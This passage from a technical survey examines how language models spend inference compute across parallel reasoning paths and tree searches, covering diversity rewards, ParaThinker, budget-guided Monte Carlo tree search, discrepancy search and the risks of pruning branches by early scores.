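The 8B model's attempts at the second illustrative problem show how branching can change a vote. The task is to find the expected number of regions in a disk divided by two perpendicular diameters and 25 random chords. The right answer is 204. In a plain vote over 512 traces, it got only 34 votes and came third, behind a wrong answer with 90. With Gambit, 42 of 256 finished traces gave 204, and it won the weighted vote by 24.0 to 21.8.

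In the example that Yang and colleagues follow most closely, the parent trace did not count the undivided disk as the first region and answered 203. A branch inherited 31,404 tokens from this parent and added 3,649 of its own, in which it tested the formula on a disk without chords, found the mistake and answered 204. The branch began about 90% of the way through the full text, so in this case the beginning was already good enough, and the extra compute was useful for a check near the end.

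### Why the beginnings must differ

Selection can't help if all the beginnings are equally good or equally bad. In the example with two plans, 52% of pairs use the same plan twice, and a scorer gains nothing by choosing between them. Repetition also makes it less likely that at least one of two finished traces is right:

- If the second trace always copies the first one's plan, the chance is 61%.
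- If the two traces choose independently, it is 73%.
- If the system makes one trace use each plan, it is 92%.

Even independent samples can be very similar when the model strongly prefers one approach. Training can make this worse. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, reproduced a 4B model that learns to open two parallel paths within its own reasoning and then summarize them. In a sample of 1,156 such pairs, GPT-5-mini gave 61.8% a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Qian and colleagues argue that this happens because training rewards only the final answer, so the model learns to follow its most reliable approach in both paths.

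In one of their examples, the model has to count the complex numbers whose fifth power equals their conjugate. It makes an algebra mistake before it splits its reasoning into two paths, and both paths repeat the mistake and confirm the wrong answer of 8 instead of 7. More variety after the split might have exposed the error, but a path that relies on the shared text would still inherit it, a problem that sampling a new beginning avoids.

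#### Rewarding a different first token

To make the paths differ, Qian and colleagues added a small reward during training when the two paths began with different tokens. Comparing only the first token of each path worked best. The paths then had far fewer words in common. Their average distance rose from 0.53–0.58 to 0.89–0.93, depending on the benchmark, on a scale from 0 (same vocabulary) to 1 (no shared words).

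Accuracy improved less. For single responses, it rose from 16.5% to 18.1% on AIME 2024 and from 18.3% to 18.5% on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 16 responses was right rose more, from 37.1% to 43.3%. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that two paths can start with different words and still use the same method. This may explain why a large change in wording brought only a small gain in accuracy.

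The diversity reward may mostly fix a problem that training for parallel paths created. With 256 responses per question on AIME 2025, the model with the reward found a right answer 57.0% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the parallel model without it. But a model trained the ordinary way, without parallel paths, reached 56.0%.

#### Planning the differences

A more direct approach is to have the model write several plans before it starts reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained an 8B model to write four short outlines of different strategies and then follow each one in a separate path. The table gives average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, with four paths per question.

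| Training and method | One path at random | Vote | At least one path right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only, independent paths | 30.3 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Examples only, outlines | 27.6 | 29.1 | 39.0 |
| With reinforcement learning, independent paths | 35.5 | 36.6 | 47.2 |
| With reinforcement learning, outlines | 38.5 | 40.5 | 50.6 |

Outlines lowered accuracy at first. They helped only after reinforcement learning had taught the model to write outlines that tend to lead to correct answers, and to follow them. Variety hurts if it pushes the model away from its best approach, for example by making half of the traces use a plan the model would not normally have picked.

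After reinforcement learning, outlines raised the vote's accuracy by 3.9 points, but they also raised the average accuracy of a single path by 2.9 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from better paths instead of more varied ones. Outlines did add some variety, increasing the average number of different answers in 256 samples per question from 23.5 to 27.6.

#### Removing duplicates

A system can also look for duplicate traces and avoid finishing all of them. *DeepPrune* (2025) uses a judge model to predict, from short extracts of two unfinished traces, whether they will reach the same answer, with an AUROC of up to 0.88. Difficulty may again account for part of that figure, since nearly all pairs agree on an easy question. The system groups the traces predicted to agree, finishes at most 20 from the largest group and takes a vote.

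This saves tokens that would have gone to repeated answers, but it is unlikely to recover a right answer that most traces miss, because the system finishes traces from the group predicted to be the largest. Yang and colleagues' results for another method, Slim-SC, are consistent with this. Slim-SC removes traces that closely resemble others but doesn't add new ones. It used 9% to 47% fewer tokens than the full vote, but its accuracy was 0.6 points lower on average.

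### Combining paths instead of choosing one

After their test with wrong prefixes, Wen and colleagues propose ParaThinker, in which the model writes up to eight paths at the same time, without scoring their beginnings. Each path starts with its own special token, and training has linked these tokens to varied solutions. While writing one path, the model can't read the others. Once the paths are written, it reads all of them and writes a single answer, reusing the computation it has already stored.

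Wen and colleagues trained 1.5B and 7B versions on about 6,200 problems with several solutions each. The figures below are average accuracy (%) on four mathematics benchmarks, with each path limited to about 16,000 tokens.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One path, up to 16,000 tokens | 49.2 | 67.4 |
| One path, up to 128,000 tokens | 49.8 | 68.9 |
| Plain vote, eight paths | 60.4 | 76.4 |
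| ParaThinker, two paths | 54.9 | 71.5 |
| ParaThinker, four paths | 59.9 | 74.0 |
| ParaThinker, eight paths | 63.2 | 77.0 |

Making a single path eight times longer added at most 1.5 points, while eight separate paths added between 9 and 14. This is good evidence for using extra tokens to start new paths once a path has enough room to finish. But with eight paths, ParaThinker beat a plain vote by just 2.8 points in the small model and 0.6 in the larger one, so most of the gain comes from making several attempts.

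The gain doesn't come from the training examples alone. When Wen and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on the same solutions one at a time, its eight-path vote scored 59.7%, slightly below the original model's. But their main experiments don't test the special starting tokens separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from more varied beginnings and how much from the way the method combines the paths.

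The best number of paths depends on the limit on total tokens. This table shows the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 at different limits.

| Paths | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 26.1 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 34.8 | 35.8 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 18.1 | 30.2 | 38.1 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| 8 | 7.9 | 22.3 | 35.0 | 41.5 | 48.1 |

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, eight paths get only 1,000 each, too few for most AIME problems, and accuracy falls to 7.9%. Two paths work best at that limit, four at the middle limits and eight at the highest. Accuracy with two and four paths falls at 128,000 tokens, possibly because the paths grow longer than the 28,000-token texts used in training.

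ParaThinker stops all its reasoning paths as soon as the first one ends, then writes its answer from what it has. With eight paths on AIME 2024, this scored 48.1%, compared with 42.5% when it waited for half or all of the paths to end. Wen and colleagues think that stopping the paths together keeps one long path from dominating the final answer. Unfinished reasoning can evidently be useful when the model reads it, whereas an ordinary vote can't count a path without an answer.

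Writing several paths in parallel also takes less time than writing the same number of tokens in one path. Each time a GPU writes a token, it has to load the model's parameters from memory, and it can use the same load to write the next token of several other paths. In Wen and colleagues' tests, writing 16 paths took less than twice as long as writing one of the same length, and ParaThinker added about 7% to the total time. These tests ran one request at a time. A busy server already shares each load among many users' requests, so extra paths would compete with them.

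The advantage also shrinks as the number of traces grows. When Yang and colleagues ran 256 traces at once on a single GPU, the stored computation filled its memory, some traces had to wait, and the delay roughly tripled. Sampling 8 or 16 beginnings may add little delay for a user who wants one quick answer, but a user who pays by the token pays for all of them.

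## Spending a search budget at different depths

Early pruning samples the beginnings of several solutions and judges each once. Tree search can sample alternatives at any step, so it has to divide its tokens among steps. In the most direct test, which was small, choosing among alternatives helped most in the first few steps. Most of the other evidence favors branching wherever the possible next steps really differ, which is often, but not always, early in the solution.

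### How a tree search uses its tokens

A tree search repeatedly expands a prefix by sampling several possible next steps, scores each resulting prefix, and decides which ones to continue. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, use a beam search with 16 prefixes at every step. The search keeps the four with the highest scores, permanently discards the other 12, and samples four continuations from each prefix it kept to produce the next 16.

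Monte Carlo tree search keeps every prefix but visits some far more often than others. Each round starts at the question and moves down the tree. At every fork, the search adds each branch's average score so far to a bonus for rarely visited branches, then follows the branch with the highest total. When it reaches the end of a path, it samples new steps there, scores them and updates the average of every prefix on that path.

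Sampling alternatives takes about the same number of tokens at any depth. Suppose a solution has ten steps of 100 tokens. Sampling 16 candidates at every step takes 16,000 tokens. Sampling 16 at only two steps, and one at each of the others, takes 4,000, whether the two steps are the first or the last. The 12,000 tokens saved are enough to generate 12 complete solutions with one candidate per step.

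The benefit varies with depth. By the same reasoning as for whole beginnings, keeping the best-scored of 16 steps raises the chance of success by about 1.77 times the standard deviation of the steps' values, times the correlation between scores and values. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain is about 11 percentage points if the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 1 point if it is 0.02. A search should therefore spend its tokens where the alternative steps differ in value and the scores reflect those differences.

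### Choosing only among the first steps

Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, tested how far into a solution this kind of choice is useful. They score steps by self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. For token i, it is

C_i = −(1/K) Σ log(K · p_i(j))

where the sum runs over all K tokens j in the vocabulary and p_i(j) is the probability the model gives to token j. The score is zero when all tokens are equally likely. A step's self-certainty is the average over its tokens, so longer steps have no automatic advantage.

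A model that is evenly split between two methods can still get a high self-certainty score. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally, so the score depends heavily on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give a score of 0.43, while 49%, 49%, 1% and 1% give 1.27.

In their main tests, Legrand and colleagues sampled 2, 4 or 8 candidates at every step and kept the one with the highest self-certainty. Steps mostly ended at a blank line. On five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, this method generally beat a single ordinary solution, and in several comparisons it matched or beat majority voting that used a similar number of tokens.

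They then sampled 16 candidates per step from the 3B Qwen model on 100 MATH500 questions, varying the number of steps after which they stopped choosing among candidates. Accuracy was highest when they chose only in the first one to five steps, and lower when they chose at every step, up to a maximum of 40. (The paper lists the limits tested as 0, 2, 3, 6 and 40 steps in one place and 1, 2, 5 and 40 in another.) In a follow-up with all five models, they chose among 16 candidates in the first three steps only, and concluded that early choices account for most of the gain.

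#### Why choosing at every step might do harm

Legrand and colleagues attribute the drop to over-optimization, meaning that choosing the most certain text too many times produces brittle or degenerate reasoning. If the drop is real, the most certain of the 16 candidates at the later steps must have been worse, on average, than a random one. Picking at random would have left the average chance of success unchanged, because the average advantage of the next step is zero, provided the model samples in the same way throughout.

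That is plausible, because a sentence that repeats the previous one may be predictable, and so have high self-certainty, without making progress. But among the models' ordinary solutions, the wrong ones often ran to the maximum length while their self-certainty fell, so the score doesn't simply favor repetition. Counting how many of the selected solutions repeat themselves or run out of steps would help test the explanation.

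The drop could also be partly due to chance. If two settings disagree on 20 of 100 questions, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The follow-up used more questions, but they came from the same benchmark whose results had suggested the three-step limit.

#### What counts as early

The test also changes two things at once, since choosing only in the first three steps affects both when the choices happen and how many there are. To show that position matters, Legrand and colleagues would need to compare this with choosing at three steps in the middle of the solution or at three random steps.

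The first five steps may also cover much of the solution. Correct solutions were most common among those with 5 to 10 steps, and five steps are at least half of such a solution. The result may not carry over to a reasoning model that writes thousands of words, where five paragraphs would be a tiny fraction of the trace.

Legrand and colleagues report that the gap in self-certainty between the best candidate and the others shrank as the solutions went on. This would explain an advantage for early choices, since the method had less basis for choosing among later candidates. After the first few steps, the gap was smaller in correct solutions than in wrong ones. They take this as a sign that successful reasoning follows a plan set early, but easy questions could produce the same pattern, since they allow fewer approaches and the model is more likely to answer them correctly.

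Despite these weaknesses, the result is useful for a small model on a tight budget. Choosing only at a few early steps takes far fewer tokens than choosing at every step, so it would be better even if the two were equally accurate.

### Why older search methods revise early choices first

Researchers in combinatorial search had already argued in the 1990s for revising early decisions first. They worked on problems such as scheduling, where a program makes one decision at a time and a heuristic (a rule of thumb) ranks the options. If following the heuristic at every step doesn't lead to a solution, the program has to choose which decision to change.

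The simplest method, depth-first search, changes the most recent choice first. Harvey and Ginsberg (1995) explain in *Limited Discrepancy Search* why this can fail badly. If an early choice has ruled out every solution, no later choice can help, but the program may spend all its time changing later choices before it returns to the early one. They add that for many problems the heuristic guiding these choices is least reliable early on, before the problem has been reduced to a manageable size.

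Their alternative assumes that the heuristic makes only a few mistakes. The program first follows the heuristic at every decision. It then tries the paths that go against the heuristic at one decision, then at two, and so on. With 30 two-way decisions, only 30 paths go against the heuristic exactly once.

Harvey and Ginsberg calculated the benefit for a tree of this size, assuming that a random choice leads from a solvable position to a dead end 20% of the time. A random path then succeeds with probability 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. A heuristic that picks correctly seven times out of eight when one of the two options is a dead end succeeds on its first try 21% of the time. Reaching an 80% chance of success takes about 1,300 random attempts but 11 with their method. Depth-first search with the same heuristic barely improves on its initial 21% in the time that 30 attempts take.

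*Depth-bounded Discrepancy Search* (Walsh, 1997) concentrates departures from the heuristic near the root. The program first follows the heuristic at every decision, then goes against it only at the first. Next it tries both options at the first decision while going against the heuristic at the second. After 2^k attempts, it has tried every combination of the first k decisions, following the heuristic at all later ones.

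Walsh's example of a heuristic that improves with depth is for dividing a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as equal as possible. The heuristic makes a fixed first decision that may be wrong, but once four or fewer numbers remain, its choice is always the best.

Walsh's experiments show that revising early choices mainly protects against rare, extremely long searches. On 10,000 solvable logic problems, depth-first search and Walsh's method both usually found a solution on the first branch they explored. At the 99th percentile, depth-first search needed 19 branches, compared with 87 for Walsh's method. But at the 99.9th percentile, it needed 761,095, compared with 859. Depth-first search was the best method on another set of problems, which had just enough freedom to be solvable.

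The order in which to revise choices remained an open question. Prosser and Unsworth point out in *Limited Discrepancy Search Revisited* that Richard Korf's improved version of Harvey and Ginsberg's method goes against the heuristic as late as possible, contrary to the original assumption, and that many later algorithms copied this order.

#### How far this applies to language models

An early mistake is less final for a language model than for the older search programs. In Harvey and Ginsberg's analysis, a wrong choice leaves no solution below it. The 1.5B model that Kim and colleagues tested still succeeded 38% of the time when it continued from the first 30% of a failed attempt. But a system answering a math question usually can't recognize a correct solution as the older programs could, so it may reach the right answer on its tenth attempt and still return a wrong one.

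The 1990s argument also doesn't support pruning openings by an early score, and is a better case for sampling varied ones. If judgments are least reliable near the root, a search should follow several early options to the end and compare the results, as discrepancy search does. Legrand and colleagues' method instead keeps one opening based on an early score and never goes back.

### Starting wide and going deeper as the budget runs out

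Most tree searches use the budget only to decide when to stop. They may still be opening new branches near the question when there are too few tokens left to finish them. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, change how Monte Carlo tree search behaves as its tokens run out. Let b be the share of the budget that remains. The method makes three changes:

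- It multiplies the bonus for rarely visited branches by b, so the search explores less over time.
- It adds a bonus for depth that grows with 1 − b, which favors paths that are close to an answer.
- It allows the search to sample a new step at any fork, and scores this option as the average score of the existing steps plus b times their variance. The search is therefore most likely to add alternatives early in its run, at forks where the existing ones have good but differing scores.

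They tested the method with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 generated tokens per question. They compared it with methods including standard tree search and repeated sampling of complete solutions, all using the same number of tokens. A reward model chose each method's final answer. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over the three budgets.

| Model and benchmark | Repeated sampling | Standard tree search | Budget-guided search |
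|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hardest MATH500 questions | 42.7 | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hardest MATH500 questions | 66.6 | 64.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, hardest MATH500 questions | 76.5 | 75.8 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 16.7 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.1 |

Standard tree search did worse than repeated sampling in five of the six rows, so branching within solutions didn't help by itself. Budget-guided search beat repeated sampling by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The token counts favor tree search because they leave out the reward model, which scores every partial solution in tree search but only complete solutions in repeated sampling. The comparison doesn't include majority voting.

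Most of the full method's improvement over standard tree search comes from exploring less over time. Across six combinations of model and budget on MATH500, standard tree search averaged 51.7% and the full method 56.2%. Without the shrinking exploration bonus, the average fell to 52.5%. Without the depth bonus, it was 56.4%, so rewarding depth directly added nothing on average.

These results support exploring widely early in the search, which isn't always early in the solution. The two usually coincide because a search has to start at the question. Miyamoto and colleagues compare a declining level of exploration with a constant one, but not with a search that starts narrow and widens later, which would better test whether the order matters.

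Some of the late effort also went to problems that the search had probably already solved. With Llama-3.1-8B and 30,000 tokens on AIME, the method found 414 correct answers across the 60 problems, compared with 144 for standard tree search, but its final answer was right on only about one more problem. Stopping once enough answers to a problem agreed could have saved those tokens for another problem.

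### When more search lowers accuracy

A tree search can also spend too much of its budget on the branches it rated highly at first. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search modeled on the game-playing program AlphaZero as its standard method. As the budget grew, the method's accuracy stopped rising and then fell. In the trees that led to wrong answers, most visits had gone to a few branches. The method then chose the most-visited branch, even though others might have been better.

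Their replacement, ReSCALE, tests the possible next steps more evenly. It first picks which candidates to test by adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of their probabilities and taking the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing candidates by probability without drawing the same one twice. It then uses a procedure called Sequential Halving. With 8 candidates and a budget of 24 simulations (passes down the tree), it works as follows:

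1. Each of the 8 candidates gets one simulation, and the method drops the worse half.
2. Each of the remaining 4 gets two more, and the method again drops the worse half.
3. Each of the last 2 gets four more, and the method keeps the better one.

The table compares the two methods on GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Both methods used Llama2-7B, an older model fine-tuned for these tasks. The figures are accuracy percentages averaged across several search settings.

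| Budget | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, standard | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

At the large budget, ReSCALE was 4.8 points better on GSM8K and 2.4 points better on Game24. At the small budget, it was slightly worse on both. Going from the medium budget (6,000 to 8,000 tokens) to the large one (16,000 to 18,000) raised ReSCALE's GSM8K score by only 0.5 points, so its main benefit is avoiding the decline. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

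This is evidence for comparing alternatives fairly before committing to one, but not for doing so only at the start, because ReSCALE makes each chosen step the new root and repeats the procedure on the steps that could follow it. The larger budgets increased the tree's width, depth and number of simulations together, so the decline can't be attributed to searching too deep.

### Branching only where the next steps differ

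Much of a typical search budget goes to near-duplicate continuations. When Huang and colleagues ran a wide beam search on GSM8K, most continuations from the same prefix had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that an embedding model represents the texts identically. Prefixes with more similar continuations tended to lead to fewer distinct answers, with an average correlation of about −0.5.

The similarity of the next steps also predicts how similar the reasoning after them will be, so Huang and colleagues use it to set the search budget. They measure uncertainty as the average difference between the candidate steps at a fork, calculated from the model's internal activations. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the search keeps only the two highest-scoring candidates and samples two continuations from each instead of four. Otherwise it uses the full budget.

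With Qwen3-32B, this reduced the tokens used by beam search by 22% to 27%, and accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +6.7 points. The 6.7-point gain equals two problems on a 30-problem AIME set. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell slightly in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The largest reduction was in Monte Carlo tree search with Qwen3-32B on MATH500, where tokens per question fell from about 134,000 to 14,000 and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%.

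The method also worked with a closed model, GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues had no access to its activations, so they measured uncertainty by how much the reward model's scores varied between candidates. Beam search then used 25% to 48% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by at most one point.

A search that used 134,000 tokens on one MATH500 question was probably far too large to begin with. As with early pruning, there is no comparison with an ordinary search small enough to use the same number of tokens.

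*Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) applies the same idea before the search branches. The model writes one next step, and a judge model checks whether alternatives are needed. If not, the search adds the step and continues. If the opening is routine, the search may therefore not branch until well into the solution.

Li tested this on the first 100 suitable questions from GSM8K and MATH500, with Qwen3-32B as both writer and judge. Compared with full beam search, it generated 78% to 82% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by at most one point. The GSM8K result is less informative because a single solution without any search already scored 96%, and the full search scored only 97% or 98%. On MATH500, a single solution scored 79%, full beam search 87%, and beam search with selective branching 86%, so the method kept most of the benefit with about a fifth of the tokens. Li didn't test whether majority voting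 with the same number of tokens would do as well.

Selective branching needs a judge that can identify when a choice matters. When Llama-3-8B was both writer and judge, adding selective branching to beam search lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 39% to 27%, below the 34% from a single solution. With Qwen3-32B as the judge and Llama still writing, accuracy was 36%. Li suggests that the weak judge too often classified alternatives as unnecessary.

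Another version of the method samples several next steps and branches if no more than half of them agree. This takes more compute, because the search samples the alternatives even when it doesn't branch. In one setting it used 81% more tokens than the full search, mainly because of a few very long solutions.

Both methods spend tokens according to uncertainty rather than position. They may still spend more near the start, since Legrand and colleagues found the largest differences between candidates there. But they can also branch at a late decision, which a search limited to the first three or five steps would miss. They can also skip a routine opening, where Shen and colleagues' experiments suggest extra help is largely wasted.

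### Lookahead that hardly affects the choice

A reasoning model can also search within a single trace by writing out several options and their consequences. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 27 models played each other at four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board where a piece can go on any empty square. For the 14 models with complete traces available, GPT-5 turned each model's traces into trees of the moves that model had considered.

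On average, the models looked at most 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 for people playing the same game, but used a different method. Models that considered more options for their immediate move won more games. After controlling for the number of options, looking further ahead made no detectable difference. The comparison can't rule out some benefit from depth, because it covered only 14 models, and those that considered more options also tended to look further ahead.

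Chen and colleagues then tried to predict the moves from the trees. One predictor scored only the board right after each possible first move. A second scored the positions at the ends of the tree and passed those values back up, assuming that each player would choose the best available move. The first predictor, which ignored the lookahead, did better for every model. When the two disagreed and one was right, the first was right in 1,236 cases and the second in 512.

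The full predictor may do badly partly because the trees are incomplete. If a model writes down only one of the opponent's possible replies, working back from that reply can give a misleading value. The researchers therefore also deleted parts of the traces of three models and had the models choose again:

- After they removed the concluding paragraphs and everything about the chosen move, the choice changed in 32% to 60% of turns.
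- When they put back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, it changed in 2.5% to 4.5%.
- When they also put back the deeper lookahead, it changed in 2.1% to 3.7%.

Restoring the deep lookahead therefore made a difference of at most 2.1 percentage points for any model. This shows that the models could make the same choice without rereading it. The lookahead may still have shaped the remaining text, as in the earlier experiments that deleted single sentences from math solutions.

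The study suggests that a model may gain more from considering another first move than from following one move further. A first move here is the next move in the game, which the model can discuss anywhere in its trace, so the result isn't about the trace's opening words. The result also doesn't apply directly to tree-search programs, which automatically pass scores from deep positions back to earlier choices, because a model reasoning in text has to make that connection itself. And one board game can't show how models use long calculations in mathematics, where later steps often depend on earlier results.

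### How an early score can lose the right branch

Searching among early steps is riskiest when the scorer is poor, because a beam search can't return to a branch it has dropped. Suppose one of 16 openings leads to the right answer and the search keeps four. Choosing at random would keep the right one 25% of the time. If scores for right and wrong openings follow normal distributions with equal variance, the search keeps the right one about 31% of the time with a scorer whose AUROC is 0.55, and about 67% of the time with one whose AUROC is 0.80.

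A beam search that prunes after every step can lose a good solution even when each round of pruning is unlikely to remove it. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping the right branch, the branch survives ten rounds only about 60% of the time.

A scorer with a consistent bias is worse still, because sampling more alternatives then lowers accuracy. In the earlier example with a good plan A and a poor plan B, the model succeeds 48% of the time without selection. If a scorer always scores plan B higher, perhaps because it looks more familiar, choosing among four openings lowers the success rate to about 22%, and choosing among 16 lowers it to 20%, the success rate of plan B.

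Evidence that low-scoring branches seldom turn out well can also be circular. *Dynamic Parallel Tree Search for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) justifies abandoning low-confidence branches with the finding that about 91% of them failed to end with the highest score. That score comes from a reward model and doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. The finding shows that early confidence predicts the reward model's later scores, and both could be too low for the same unusual but correct approach.

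Judging branches by similarity has a different weakness, because two steps that differ only by a minus sign may have almost identical embeddings but lead to different answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their analysis gives no upper limit on the chance of discarding a correct branch.

Monte Carlo tree search is safer in principle because its bonus for rarely visited branches can lead it to revisit one that first scored badly. With a fixed budget, though, the tokens may run out before that happens. Sequential Halving does not return to candidates it has dropped, and in the example with 24 simulations, it drops half of them after testing each once.

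The simplest way to avoid losing the right opening is to drop fewer branches while the scores are still unreliable. With an AUROC of 0.55, keeping eight of the 16 openings instead of four raises the chance of keeping the right one from 31% to about 57%. But the search then has twice as many branches to continue, so each gets half as many of the remaining tokens.
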